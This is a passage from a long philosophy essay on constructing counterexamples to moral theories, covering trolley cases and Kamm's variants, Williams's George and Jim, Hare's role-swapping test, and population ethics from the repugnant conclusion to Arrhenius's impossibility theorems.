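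Utilitarianism's verdict depends on how much the monster gains, not on how happy it ends up, so a monster that starts in agony avoids Parfit's objection. The new case shows that one individual's interests can sometimes outweigh everyone else's. Chappell concludes that the original case really bothers people because they think benefits to the worse off matter more. That seems right, but it doesn't help utilitarians much, because they have to count a unit of happiness for a blissful monster as equal to a unit for a starving child.

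### Varying what the theory ignores

Another way to construct a counterexample is to compare two cases that are the same in everything the theory counts but differ in something else. The theory must give the same verdict on both, so if your own judgement changes, the theory has missed something. Butler's evenly balanced cases worked in much this way. Nozick compares two lives that contain the same total happiness, one getting steadily better and the other steadily worse. Anyone who counts only the total should be indifferent between them, but most of us prefer the life that improves, and Nozick thought we would give up some happiness to have it.

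*The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967) introduced the most famous cases of this kind. In one case, a mob will kill five hostages unless a judge has someone executed for a certain crime. Nobody knows who did it, but the judge could frame an innocent man. In the other, the driver of a runaway tram is heading for five men on the track and can only steer onto another track, where there is one man. Foot gave the mob five hostages so that the numbers would match. If only the number of deaths matters, the judge and the driver should both cause one death to prevent five. Most people think the driver should steer towards the one man, but are appalled at the idea of framing an innocent person.

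A utilitarian may object that the judge would also corrupt the courts, which would have bad effects later. Foot anticipated this and replaced the judge with a private person who kills someone and passes him off as the criminal. She found that we are still horrified.

Foot was mainly interested in why we judge the cases differently. Catholic moralists explained this with the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm you merely foresee when you could not permissibly aim at it, either as your goal or as a means to it. The judge needs his victim to die, but the driver doesn't need the man on the track to die. If the man manages to cling to the side of the tunnel, the driver will not jump down and kill him with a crowbar. Foot had once found this convincing, but now preferred to say that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help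 them. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few as possible, whereas the judge would be injuring one man in order to help others.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, tested this explanation by changing who is in control. She took it to rest partly on the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. That principle explains well why a surgeon must not cut up a healthy young man to get organs for five dying patients. But suppose the driver has fainted and you are a passer-by next to a switch. You will let five people die unless you throw the switch, which would kill one. The principle implies that you may not throw it. Thomson thought that you may, so she rejected the principle.

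Perhaps the surgeon's fault is that he uses the young man, whereas you would not be using the man on the side track. On Thomson's test, you use a person to save the five only if you could not have saved them had he vanished just before you acted. She then changed the case so that the side track loops back to the main one. A trolley turned onto the loop would hit the five from the other side if the man there were not heavy enough to stop it. Now you do need him there, just as the surgeon needs the young man. A rule against using people in this sense therefore forbids you to turn the trolley, but Thomson could not believe that an extra bit of track made a major moral difference.

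In another of her cases, you can stop the trolley only by pushing a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people say you must not. The number of deaths is the same as in the switch case, so the footbridge case counts against any theory that considers only how many die. It also makes the loop case harder to understand, because a man's body stops the trolley in both, but only pushing the man off the footbridge seems to be murder.

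A defender of a principle that fails one of these tests can question the judgement instead of giving up the principle. Psychologists have since run many experiments on how people judge trolley cases. Thomson also changed her mind. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, an article that disputes her later view, records that she no longer thought she had been right to reject Foot's solution. In 2008 she imagined a bystander who could also turn the trolley on himself. She argued that he is not obliged to do that, and that if he would not sacrifice himself, he may not sacrifice a stranger. This case led her to abandon a judgement she had relied on in 1985.

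In 1975, the American philosopher James Rachels did the reverse, varying a feature that a theory does count and keeping everything else fixed. The theory was that killing is in itself worse than letting die, which many doctors relied on when they condemned mercy killing but allowed patients to die. *Equilíbrio Reflexivo* (Galvão, 2024), a Portuguese encyclopedia article on reflective equilibrium, retells his two stories. In the first, a man who stands to inherit his young cousin's fortune drowns the child in the bath and makes it look like an accident. In the second, a man with the same motive goes into the bathroom to do the same, finds the child already drowning, and watches, ready to push his head under if necessary. The theory implies that the first man acted worse. Rachels saw no moral difference between them, and concluded that the distinction between killing and letting die has no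 moral importance in itself.

### Kagan on paired cases

Shelly Kagan challenged this way of arguing in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988), and Galvão sets out his reasoning. When you draw a general conclusion from a single pair of cases, you assume that a factor makes a difference either in every pair or in none. Kagan thought the only reason to believe this was the view that an act's moral status is a sum to which each factor adds or subtracts a separate amount.

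If the status of an act is *a* + *b* + *c*, lowering *a* by 5 lowers the total by 5, whatever *b* and *c* are. But if it is *a* × *b* + *c*, changing *a* makes no difference when *b* is zero. G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. *The Significance of Value Additivity* illustrates his point with a football team of mediocre players who work well together and beat a team of brilliant individualists.

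In Kagan's own example, you defend yourself against an attacker either by pushing him over a cliff or by not telling him that he is about to walk off it. The two cases seem morally equivalent. Someone who believes that killing is usually worse than letting die can agree, and add that the difference disappears when the person who dies is an aggressor. This may be true or false, but the additive assumption rules it out before anyone has looked at the evidence.

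Galvão replies that the damage depends on what you want to prove. One pair of cases can show that a factor sometimes matters, but not that it never does. The judge and the tram driver therefore still count against the theory that only the number of deaths matters. Rachels's drownings are good evidence against the claim that killing is always worse than letting die, other things being equal, but poor evidence that the distinction is irrelevant everywhere. Defenders of the distinction still have something to explain, since nobody in the bathroom is acting in self-defence.

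### Kamm's successive variants

Comparing many cases is one way to avoid relying too heavily on a single pair. In *Thinking about Cases* (2001), Kagan describes how philosophers refine a principle by testing each possible revision against a set of cases that often differ only slightly. Frances Kamm has been especially persistent in using this method. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007) and earlier work, she states a principle, constructs a variant case that might contradict it, and revises the principle if it does.

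Suppose the principle is that you may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people but may not create a new one. That allows you to throw the switch and forbids you to push the man off the bridge. Now imagine the trolley can't be turned, but the five are sitting on a large turntable that you can swing out of the trolley's way. Swinging it will start a rockslide that kills a bystander. You would be creating a new threat, yet Kamm thinks you may do it, so the principle needs revising. Now suppose the only way to save the five is to blow up the trolley with a grenade, which will also kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may not do this, although the bystander's death is an unwanted side effect in both cases.

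Kamm looked for a principle that would separate the turntable from the grenade. Very roughly, she proposed that an innocent person's death may result from the greater good itself, but not from something that is merely a means to it. Swinging the turntable moves the five out of danger, and the rockslide results from their being safe. The grenade's explosion is a means of making them safe. To handle Thomson's loop, Kamm also distinguished doing something *in order* to bring about an effect from doing it *because* the effect will occur. You turn the trolley in order to remove the threat that the five face now. You would not turn it if it were going to come round and kill them anyway, so you act because it will hit the man, but you need not act in order to hit him.

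The method makes a principle's weaknesses hard to hide, but each step depends on another judgement, and people become less sure of their judgements as the cases grow more intricate. A reader who sees no difference between the rockslide and grenade cases has no reason to accept a principle designed to separate them. Kagan finds it puzzling that such small changes in a story produce such large changes in our reactions.

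### Setting the theory against a commitment

In 1973, the British philosopher Bernard Williams tested utilitarianism with two stories in which other people's choices put someone in a difficult position. To construct this kind of counterexample, a philosopher starts with something a person has built his life around, then sets what everyone else will do so that the person must act against it to produce the best total result.

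George is a chemist with small children and poor health, and he can't find work. A colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons, which George has always opposed. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Jim is a botanist travelling in South America who arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. Their captain tells Jim that, as a guest's privilege, he may shoot one villager and the others will go free. If Jim declines, the soldiers will shoot all twenty.

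Utilitarianism implies that George should take the job and that Jim should shoot. Williams thought the first verdict was wrong and the second was probably right, but he objected to how obvious the theory makes them both. It counts a killing by Jim as no different from any other death. It also counts George's deepest convictions as just more preferences to add to the total, so he must abandon them whenever, given other people's plans, doing so yields a higher total. Foot had noticed a similar difficulty. If doing harm is morally no different from failing to prevent it, anyone who wants us to do something wicked has only to threaten to do something worse if we refuse.

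A utilitarian can reply that the villagers have commitments too, and that nineteen people Jim could have saved will die if he refuses to kill one. It is also unclear whether a commitment deserves respect merely because it is deep, since a bigot's may be as deep as George's. This reply is strong in Jim's case, where Williams himself was inclined to accept the utilitarian verdict that Jim should shoot. His remaining objection there is that a theory can give the right answer for a reason that leaves out most of what makes the choice terrible. George's story is the better counterexample, but its weakness is that it is hard to know how much good he would do by working slowly.

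### Exchanging places

R. M. Hare tested moral judgements by swapping people's roles and keeping everything else the same. In an example from *Freedom and Reason* (1963), A owes money to B, and B owes money to C. The law allows creditors to send their debtors to prison, and B is inclined to say that he ought to have A locked up. But if he really means that he *ought* to, he must make the same judgement about any situation of the same kind, including his own, and so accept that C ought to lock him up. If he can't accept that, he has to give up his judgement about A. The argument still applies if B owes nobody anything, because he can imagine being in A's position.

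The principle under test, that creditors ought to imprison debtors who don't pay, implies the same verdict before and after the exchange, but B's willingness to accept it may change. Galvão lists Hare among the philosophers who distrust moral intuitions because they may simply reflect our upbringing. This test suited Hare because B only has to answer honestly about what he could accept for himself, and doesn't need an intuition that debtors' prisons are wrong.

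A thief might use the same argument on a judge, who would not want to go to prison either. Hare answered that the judge must imagine being everyone his decision affects, including the people whom thieves will rob. He had more trouble with the fanatic, such as a Nazi who sincerely agrees that he too should die if he turns out to be Jewish. Hare admitted that the argument could not refute such a person, but thought there were very few of them. The test works best on principles that people accept because they expect to benefit from them.

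### Choosing a small case

Any of these operations can produce a catastrophe, and hardly anyone will defend the theory's verdict in such a case. But a catastrophe refutes only an absolute rule, and the rule's defender can retreat to the pro tanto claim. For a subtler case, the University of Colorado notes recommend listing the reasons people usually give for thinking an act wrong and describing an instance to which none of them applies. For example, people who claim that adultery is always wrong can point out that it typically breaks a promise, deceives a spouse, and risks hurting the spouse and any children. None of these reasons applies to a childless couple who give each other permission to sleep with other people at a party they are both attending. This case has some force against both the absolute and the pro tanto claim, though it won't persuade anyone who thinks that marriage is also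 a promise to God.

A new principle shows how the operations differ. Suppose someone proposes that we should always do what most of the people affected prefer.

This principle counts how many people prefer an option, so the counterexample makes the majority as large as possible. Suppose everyone in a village prefers to keep drinking from the old well, and only you know that the water has started to make people ill. You can shut off the pump tonight but have no time to consult anyone. The principle implies that you should leave it running, which seems wrong. A defender can reply that the principle was meant to count what people would prefer if they knew the facts. This sensible amendment removes the conflict.

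A counterexample is stronger when it varies something the principle ignores. Take the principle that a group should do what most of its members prefer. Ten people in an office order a single dish for lunch every day, and six prefer curry while four prefer soup. If nobody minds much, curry is the obvious choice. Now suppose that one of the four can't eat curry and will have to go without lunch. The vote is still six to four, so the principle still implies that they should order curry, yet most people would order soup. The defender can't appeal to the facts this time because everyone in the office knows them. He could also count how strongly people feel, but that would be a different theory, and it may have a problem with utility monsters.

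A historian's commitment to the truth can also provide a counterexample. She is writing a book about a massacre in her town, and most of the people it will affect want her to leave out who took part. The principle implies that she should. Even readers who think she might reasonably spare the families will probably doubt that the majority's preference alone determines what she should do.

Exchanging places gives a less definite result. For example, the people in six of a building's ten flats might prefer that the other four do all the cleaning. Most of the majority would object if they had to change places with the minority, and in that case they don't really accept majority rule. But a firm believer in majority rule might say that he would do the cleaning without complaint, and his position would then be consistent.

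After the lunch and the book, the defender may retreat to the claim that a majority's preference always counts for something. Testing this requires a case in which it seems to count for nothing. A man in the same office has recently divorced, and his nine colleagues would all enjoy hearing why, but he would rather not tell them. It is hard to believe that their curiosity gives him even a weak reason to speak, outweighed by his privacy. If it gives him no reason at all, the weaker claim is also false. But Kagan's warning about pairs applies here too, because the same nine people's preferences may count for a good deal when they are deciding where to hold the office party.

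## Chains of small steps and impossibility theorems

A counterexample to one moral theory usually supports a rival that gives a better verdict on the same case. In population ethics, however, every rival may face counterexamples of its own. This field deals with choices that affect how many people will ever live and who they will be, such as a couple's decision to have a child or a government's efforts to prevent human extinction. Philosophers and economists have been finding counterexamples to one another's theories in this field since the 1980s, and some have proved that no theory can avoid all of them.

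The theories rank outcomes, not acts, and assign each person's life a number for its welfare. A life above zero is worth living, a life below zero is bad for the person who lives it, and a life at zero is neither. *Moral Uncertainty about Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) describes the two most famous theories. The total view adds up the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and the average view divides that sum by the number of people. The two agree whenever the number of people is fixed, so only cases where it varies can distinguish them.

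### The repugnant conclusion

The welfare of 10 billion people at welfare 100 adds up to 1 trillion. Any population of more than 1 trillion people at welfare 1 has a larger sum, so the total view ranks it higher. However high the welfare of the first population, the total view will rank a large enough population at welfare 1 above it. Derek Parfit described this result in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and named it the Repugnant Conclusion.

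A life at welfare 1 is hard to picture, and most people probably picture one that is too good. Parfit wrote of a world of muzak and potatoes. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, adds that Parfit meant people who have only a tiny amount of joy in their entire lives, not people who earn a modest living and drive home to the suburbs. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, mentions that a life could have such low welfare because its ecstasies only just outweigh its agonies, or because all the good things in it are of poor quality.

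Parfit's case, like Nozick's utility monster, supplies as much as you like of the one thing the theory counts. You could answer it by replacing the total view with another theory, but Parfit also reached the same conclusion through an argument that does not assume the total view.

### Mere addition

The route begins with three populations.

- A: 100 people at welfare 100.
- A+: the same 100 people at 100, and another 100 people at 20.
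- B: 200 people at 65.

The change from A to A+ harms nobody. The first 100 people are as well off as before, and the others have lives worth living. A+ is unequal, but not because anyone took something from anyone else. A+ therefore seems no worse than A.

In the change from A+ to B, half the people fall from a welfare level of 100 to 65, and the other half rise from 20 to 65. Total welfare rises from 12,000 to 13,000, average welfare rises from 60 to 65, and the inequality disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* says it is hard to deny that a step like this is an improvement, since the second population has both higher average welfare and more equality.

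If A+ is no worse than A, and B is better than A+, then B is better than A, provided that we can compare all three. The same steps can be applied to B, by adding 200 people at 13 and then bringing all 400 to 42.25. Each round doubles the population and leaves everyone with 65 per cent of the previous level. After ten rounds there are 102,400 people at about 1.35. Someone who thought the total view absurd could have agreed to every step, yet the argument implies that this population is better than the 100 people at 100.

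### The average view and its relatives

The average view avoids the repugnant conclusion, since a trillion people at 1 have an average of only 1, but it runs into trouble with smaller populations. If there are 10 people at 100, adding one person at −10 makes the average 990 ÷ 11 = 90, while adding ten people at 50 makes it 1,500 ÷ 20 = 75. The average view therefore implies that creating one person whose life is worse than nothing is better than creating ten people whose lives are good. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion.

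Parfit had already rejected the average view because of what seems to me a very clear counterexample, in which nearly everyone suffers. Suppose ten people live at −50, and any children they have will live at −40. Ten such children would raise the average from −50 to −45, so on the average view, creating them is an improvement, even though it adds only ten more terrible lives.

The economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed a different repair. On their critical-level view, you subtract a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding up. If the critical level is 20, a life at 1 counts as −19, and adding a trillion such lives makes an outcome much worse. But a life at 15 counts as −5, even though it is good for the person living it. If we start again with 10 people at 100, adding one person at −10 lowers the score by 30, while adding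 ten people at 15 lowers it by 50. So the critical-level view also implies that it can be better to add a miserable life than to add good ones.

The view can even rank a world of people who all have lives worth living below a world in which everyone is in torment. 1,000 people at −100 score −120,000, while 24,001 people at 15 score −120,005. Lowering the critical level reduces this problem but brings back the original one. Even at a level of 20, more than 800 billion people at 21 outscore 10 billion people at 100. The nearer the level is to zero, the worse the lives in the higher-scoring population can be.

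Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, tried a compromise that behaves like the total view when the population is small and like the average view when it is large. He multiplied average welfare by 1 + *k* + *k*² and so on, with one term for each person and *k* between 0 and 1, so that the multiplier grows more slowly than the population. Arrhenius sets *k* at 0.9 and starts with a single person at 100. If you add two people at 1, the average is 34 and the multiplier is 2.71, which gives about 92. If you instead add one person at −1, the average is 49.5 and the multiplier is 1.9, which gives about 94, so adding the unhappy life again ranks higher.

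The philosopher Theodore Sider avoided this by ranking people instead. The happiest person's welfare counts in full, the next person's counts *k* times as much, the next person's *k*² times, and so on. Lives below zero are ranked separately, starting with the most miserable. Let *k* be 0.5. Two people at 100 score 100 + 50 = 150. One person at 110 and another at 85 score 110 + 42.5 = 152.5. The second pair scores higher even though it has less total welfare, shared less equally. Sider did not advocate the formula for this reason.

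### Arrhenius's impossibility theorem

Arrhenius proved in 2000 that no formula can rank every population against every other by welfare alone and also satisfy six conditions. If the right formula must do both, further search won't find it.

1. If two populations are the same size and everyone in the first is better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
2. If it is bad to add some people who are worse off than the existing ones, it is at least as bad to add a larger number who are worse off still.
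3. For some number *n*, adding *n* people with excellent lives and one person with a slightly bad life is at least as good as adding *n* + 1 people with lives barely worth living.
4. The theory does not imply the repugnant conclusion.
5. The theory does not imply the Sadistic Conclusion.
6. A perfectly equal population is never worse than an unequal one of the same size with a lower average.

The third condition looks odd, but it is a very weak requirement. It rules out theories on which no amount of happiness can make up for one slightly unhappy life.

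The proof constructs five populations and shows that the conditions rank them in a circle. Let excellent lives have welfare 100, and let lives barely worth living have welfare 1, 2, 3 or 4. Suppose that the number in the third condition is 10. The fourth condition implies that, for some population with excellent lives, no number of lives barely worth living is better. Suppose that 100 people are enough for this. Other numbers would also work.

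- P: 110 people at 100 and one at −1.
- Q: 100 people at 100 and 11 at 4.
- R: 100 people at 100 and 11,010 at 3.
- S: 11,110 people at 2.
- T: 110 people at 100 and 11,000 at 1.

P is at least as good as Q by the third condition, since each adds 11 people to the same 100.

Q is at least as good as R. By the fourth condition, the 100 people at 100 are at least as good on their own as 11,110 people at 4. By the sixth, those 11,110 people are at least as good as R, which has the same number of people, an average of about 3.9, and a lot of inequality. So the 100 people on their own are at least as good as R. Suppose Q were worse than R. Then Q would be worse than the 100 people on their own, which means that adding 11 people at 4 was bad. But R adds more people at a lower level, which is at least as bad by the second condition. So Q can't be worse than R.

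R is better than S by the first condition, because the two are the same size and everyone in R has at least 3. S is at least as good as T by the sixth, because T is unequal and its average is just under 2. T is at least as good as P by the fifth, because both start with the same 110 people and it can't be better to add a bad life than to add good ones. Since P is also at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, P would have to be better than itself.

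Every theory rejects at least one of the judgments that form the circle. The total view ranks R above Q. The average view and the critical-level view rank P above T, and Sider's formula ranks T above S. A theory that looks only at the worst-off person ranks Q above P. The theorem implies that no future theory can avoid this either. If every theory must give some verdict as bad as these, then one such verdict is not enough to refute a theory. A critic also has to argue that a rival's worst verdict is easier to accept.

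Someone who accepts the repugnant conclusion rejects the fourth condition and so avoids the contradiction. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proved a stronger theorem that does not need that condition. He asked whether such a person would also accept what he calls the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose one world contains 10 billion people at welfare level 100, and another contains 1 billion people at −100 and a crowd at 1. The tormented billion subtract 100 billion from the second world's total, so on the total view that world is better once the crowd exceeds 1.1 trillion. You could accept the repugnant conclusion and still reject this one, perhaps because you think suffering matters more than happiness.

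The new theorem has five conditions, which are also inconsistent. One, slightly stronger than a ban on the Very Repugnant Conclusion, is that adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of horrible ones along with any number that are barely worth living. Two others resemble the first and third conditions above. A fourth is a weaker ban on sadism, which requires only that there be *some* number of lives at *some* level of misery that it is never better to add than lives worth living. The fifth is that it is worth making the best-off person slightly worse off to bring enough worse-off people up to her new level.

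The proof assumes that one can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of small steps. On a theory of welfare where no number of small improvements would turn a drab life into an excellent one, a ranking can meet all five conditions. But then there must be a gap somewhere between the two that small improvements can't close, and it is hard to say where.

### Theories that weigh several values

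Most people who recoil from the repugnant conclusion care about more than welfare, and might say that the crowded world lacks culture and dignity. Cowen argued that the problem reappears in another form when such values are counted. He set out four requirements for any theory that ranks outcomes by weighing values against each other.

- It can rank all outcomes.
- Total welfare is one of the values that count.
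- No single value can outweigh all the others merely because there is enough of it.
- No value shrinks to practically nothing at the margin, so a large enough addition to it always makes a real difference.

If one world is 10 points ahead of another in culture and dignity, and every million happy people added to the second are worth 1 point, the second draws level after 10 million people and then overtakes the first. It also overtakes the first if each million adds less than the one before in the pattern 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, although that sum takes more than 12,000 additions to pass 10. The total from added people stays below a fixed limit only if the additions shrink fast enough, as in 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on, which never reaches 2. In that case, another trillion happy people eventually add practically nothing. The third requirement rules out the first two sums and the fourth rules out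 the last.

Cowen's result is broad but less surprising than Arrhenius's, because his third and fourth requirements come close to openly contradicting each other. *The train to crazy town*, an essay on the limits of utilitarian reasoning, notes that Cowen later found the same structure in puzzles about risk. In one, from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, a button has a 51 per cent chance of doubling all the welfare in existence and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected welfare by 1.02, so anyone who maximises expected welfare should keep pressing it. After ten presses, the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840.

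### Judging the steps or judging the end

Someone who follows the mere addition argument to its end and dislikes the conclusion can reason in two ways, which Armstrong, in *Integral versus differential ethics*, names after the two halves of calculus. They can reason differentially, judging each small change to be an improvement and accepting the total change, whatever it turns out to be. Or they can reason integrally, starting from the judgment that the total change made things worse and concluding that at least one of the small changes must have done so too.

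Armstrong leans toward the integral approach in population ethics, and thinks philosophers overuse the differential approach because it is easier to take things apart. In *Integral vs differential ethics, continued*, he admits that the rejected step is not wrong in itself, and that a fairly arbitrary barrier stops the process. He is in the same position as someone facing the paradox of the heap, where removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

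One reader replied that this is just reflective equilibrium. A short version of the argument has three premises, one rule of inference and one unwelcome conclusion, and you have to give up one of your five beliefs about them. Four of the five choices make you an integral reasoner. The reply is right about the logic, but the logic doesn't determine which belief to give up, and readers chose differently. Some rejected the step that adds people, others rejected the step that shares out welfare, and one had always found the repugnant conclusion obviously true.

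An integral reasoner must also accept whatever principle explains the rejected step. According to Arrhenius, Parfit came to doubt that mere addition is harmless when the extra people are much worse off than everyone else. This doubt seems reasonable in the case of A+. But if adding people at 20 makes an outcome worse although their lives are good, then adding enough of them will probably be worse than adding one person in misery, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. Arrhenius left the principle of mere addition out of his conditions for this reason, so rejecting it does not avoid the theorem.

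The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008) defends the repugnant conclusion with four lines of argument. He holds that the case against it rests on a bare intuition, which several distorting influences could explain, and that each theory designed to avoid it has even less acceptable results. The theorem supports only the last of these claims, which depends heavily on whether creating a few miserable people instead of many happy ones really is worse than preferring the crowd at welfare level 1.

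In *Does the repugnant conclusion have any probative force?*, Cowie points out that some philosophers defend the total view by saying that a barely worthwhile life is quite good by present standards, while others attack it by saying that such a life is dreary. He argues that neither side has good grounds, because we don't have a clear enough idea of what a minimally good life is like. If he is right, people who react strongly to the crowded world are reacting to something they have filled in for themselves. This objection is harder to apply to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, since everyone has a fair idea of what torment is.

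### Giving up the ranking

All of these arguments chain comparisons together, so one way to resist them is to deny that this is always valid. Larry Temkin has argued that "better than" may not be transitive, which means that B could be better than A, and C better than B, without C being better than A. His main example concerns pain. A very slightly milder pain that lasts many times as long is surely worse than a day of torture, and a still milder and much longer pain is worse again. Repeating this step eventually leads to the conclusion that the itch of a mosquito bite, lasting for an immensely long life, is worse than the day of torture, which almost nobody believes. Temkin's suggestion would let us accept every step without accepting this conclusion.

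Some philosophers reply that transitivity is part of what "better" means. Arrhenius is inclined to agree but has a second answer that doesn't depend on this. One can restate the theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without mentioning betterness or appealing to transitivity. Every available option in some situation then turns out to be forbidden, which is no easier to accept than a contradiction. Temkin himself worries that without transitivity there might be no rational basis for choosing between almost any alternatives.

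A milder proposal is that some populations are incomparable, so that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The 2000 proof requires complete comparability. Without it, a theory that avoids the repugnant conclusion needs to imply only that some excellent population is either at least as good as each drab one or incomparable with it, and the proof no longer produces the circle of five populations. Arrhenius doubted that this helps a theory concerned only with welfare. He saw no good reason why a population of very happy people should be incomparable with a population of barely happy ones if we can compare one person's welfare with another's. Incomparability is much more plausible if several values count and have no common scale.

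The 2011 theorem does not assume that all populations are comparable, so holding that some are incomparable is not enough to avoid its conclusion. But its conditions require one population to be "at least as good as" another, and someone who believes in incomparability could accept only the weaker claim that it isn't worse. Whether this solves the problem or avoids it depends on what one wants a theory for.

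In 1996 Cowen called it "a surrender, not a solution". He thought that nobody could find the repugnant conclusion repugnant without first comparing the two worlds. Years later, in an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill, he was more willing to accept it. He said that the assumption that a theory can rank everything "doesn't really work anywhere", and that utilitarian calculation is good for middle-sized questions such as rent control and tariffs. *The train to crazy town* adopts roughly this position, with a little over 60 per cent confidence, and treats utilitarianism as a model that holds within a certain range. That fits how most people use the theory, but it means that utilitarianism, like Ross's list of duties, stops giving verdicts where the cases get difficult.

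Greaves and Ord suggest that we might accept uncertainty about which theory is right and act on the average of the theories' verdicts, weighted by how likely we think each theory is. They compare 4 people at welfare level 50 with 16 people at level 25. The average view favours the first group by 25 and the total view favours the second by 200, so with equal confidence in both, the larger group wins. With 90 per cent confidence in the average view and 10 per cent in the total view, the smaller group wins by 22.5 to 20. But if the larger group has 32 people, the total view favours it by 600, and it wins by 60 to 22.5. This arithmetic relies on the contested assumption that a unit of value on one theory equals a unit on the other. Given such a common scale, Greaves and Ord show that in large enough populations the total view, or a critical-level view close to it, overrides its rivals even for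 someone who has very little confidence in it. Their method therefore leads back to versions of the repugnant conclusion, and they concede that a reader may take this as an argument against the method.

### Paradox as an argument for error theory

In *Why Moral Paradoxes Support Error Theory*, Christopher Cowie draws a more radical lesson. Moral error theory is the view that no moral claim is true. Most people reject it at once, because it implies that the claim "the Holocaust was wrong" is not true. Cowie replies that everyone else is committed to something dreadful too. Arrhenius's conditions can't all be true, so anyone who thinks there are moral truths must accept that one of the conditions is false. If the first is false, for example, a population in which everyone is better off can be no better, or even worse, than one in which everyone is worse off.

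Only the error theorist avoids this. He denies that the happier population is better, worse or equal, since he thinks no such comparison is true. In the same way, he denies that the Holocaust was wrong without holding that it was permissible. Cowie makes the same argument about trolley cases. Everyone else must accept either that some distinction that seems morally trivial matters a great deal or that we should push the man off the footbridge, but the error theorist can deny both.

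An obvious objection is that the error theorist gives up every moral conviction to avoid giving up one. Cowie answers that the number of odd results is a poor measure of a theory. A theory of cheese that wrongly excludes cottage cheese, burger cheese and cream cheese is better than one whose only mistake is to count the moon as cheese. He claims only that error theory's odd results are not much worse than those of its rivals, so that arguments about metaphysics and knowledge can decide between them.

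Even the modest claim seems too strong. Someone who believes in moral truths knows that at least one of Arrhenius's five conditions is false but doesn't have to be sure which. She can remain fairly confident of each, just as someone who has lost one of five keys can be fairly confident that she still has any particular one. The error theorist has to be confident that neither the five conditions nor any other claims that made the puzzle worth worrying about are true.

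### The 2021 joint statement

In 2021, 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, including Ng, Greaves and Ord, published a joint statement, *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh et al. 2021). They hold that a theory of population ethics can be adequate without avoiding the repugnant conclusion, and that avoiding it should no longer be the field's main goal. One of them, the economist Dean Spears (2021), explained in a post that they agreed for different reasons: some think the repugnant conclusion is true, some are unsure but think it would not matter much if it were, and others think it makes no sense.

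Readers of the post objected less to the claim than to how it was made. Several said the paper contained little argument and drew its force from the list of names. One compared it to a petition and cited the philosopher Agnes Callard, who thinks philosophers should not address petitions to one another. He also pointed out that nobody had surveyed the field, and that there might be thirty equally prominent people on the other side. Another complained that researchers could learn from the statement what to stop doing, but not what to do instead.

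Defenders answered that Parfit had founded the field on the assumption that a good theory must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and that the name he gave it made accepting it sound perverse. They argued that if the arguments against that assumption had been in print for decades without much effect, it was reasonable to gather them in one place. Spears added that joint statements are common in other disciplines, and that this one took a position on a substantive question.

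The impossibility theorems give the statement more support than its critics allowed. No theory can satisfy all of Arrhenius's conditions, so we can't require an adequate theory to satisfy every one. But the theorems don't show which condition to drop, and the signatories needed a separate reason for dropping the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A theorist who takes their advice must also decide what to say about the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which many people who can accept the Repugnant Conclusion will find much harder to accept.

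## What to do when theory and judgement conflict

In 1957 the Australian philosopher H. J. McCloskey published a case that became a standard objection to utilitarianism. A rape in an American town has stirred up hatred against the town's black residents, and most white people believe that one particular black man is guilty. The sheriff knows that he is innocent. Framing him would keep the town quiet, but if the sheriff keeps looking for the real culprit, there will be a riot that will probably kill several people. Utilitarianism seems to imply that the sheriff should frame the man, and nearly everyone judges that he should not. Foot's case of a judge facing a mob that holds five hostages is a later version.

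DeGrazia and Millum, in *Methodology*, a chapter on reasoning in bioethics, give three ways to resolve a conflict between a principle and a judgement about a case. You can reject the principle, reject the judgement, or argue that the two don't actually conflict. You can also leave the conflict unresolved.

### Denying that the verdict follows

A utilitarian can point out that the sheriff's plot might be exposed. Suppose the riot would kill ten people, while exposure would cause unrest that kills a hundred. If the chance of exposure is 10 per cent, framing the man leads to his death and an average of ten more. Those eleven expected deaths exceed the riot's ten, so according to utilitarianism the sheriff should not frame him.

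If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to six lives, and utilitarianism again implies that the sheriff should carry out the frame-up. The critic can lower the figure further by adding that the real rapist is dead and the sheriff has no accomplices. The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, himself a utilitarian, conceded that a critic can always strengthen the story until utilitarianism has this implication.

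### Revising the theory

The British philosopher E. F. Carritt raised a similar objection before McCloskey. Rawls answered it in *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), when he was more sympathetic to utilitarianism than he later became. He distinguished justifying a practice from justifying an act that falls under it. A judge sends a man to prison because he broke the law, while a legislator supports having prisons because they make society better off. On this view, the legislator should consider the general happiness and the judge should apply the rules.

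Rawls compared punishment with baseball. A batter can't claim a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on the whole, since the rules define what a strike is and allow him three. Likewise, anyone who wants to punish innocent people for the public good must propose a new practice. Rawls described one, which he called "telishment". Under it, officials may convict an innocent person if they think this would stop a wave of similar crimes. Rawls asked who would keep these officials in check, and how people would regard the courts once any convict might be innocent. He thought it most unlikely that such an institution would increase happiness.

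This is a good argument against telishment, but the sheriff wants to cheat once, in secret, within the existing institution, not create a new one. He can break its rules by planting evidence, unlike a batter, who can't take a fourth strike.

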